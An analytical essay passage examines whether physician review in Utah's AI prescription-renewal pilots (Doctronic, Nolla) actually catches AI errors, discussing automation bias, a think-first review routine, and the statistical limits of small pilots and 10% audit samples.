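The early results can't confirm that physician review catches the AI's mistakes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Because the second physician saw only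 cases where the first had disagreed, the second review could raise the approval rate but couldn't catch a bad renewal that the first had accepted. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

An agreement rate may reveal little about deference. Suppose the physicians behaved like the participants in Shaw and Nave's research, who accepted 93% of right AI answers and 80% of wrong ones. They would then agree with 91% of the answers from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and 93% from one that was never wrong. Physicians reviewing familiar drugs probably defer less than that, but the agreement rate doesn't show how much less. The same goes for Nolla's statement that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its AI's recommendations.

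The first phase of such a pilot is therefore a good place for a think-first routine, even if the AI turns out to be so accurate that the routine isn't worthwhile later. The physicians would decide whether to renew each prescription before seeing the AI's recommendation. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts Doctronic's first phase at 250 patients. At 3 minutes each, these decisions would take 12.5 hours, and those for Nolla's first 100 patients would take 5 hours. Before deciding whether to reduce review, the state would learn how often the physicians agreed with the AI without having seen its recommendation. The physicians would still depend on the information the AI had collected, so they couldn't allow for a side effect it had failed to ask about.

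Small first phases also can't rule out rare harms. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, and with 100 patients it could be as high as about 3%. Accounts differ on how much checking follows at Doctronic. Stanford Health Policy describes physicians reviewing the next 1,000 patients after the fact, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. A 10% sample would leave out about nine in ten dangerous renewals. The AI has to pass complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one, but outside the sample somebody would first have to suspect that something was wrong.
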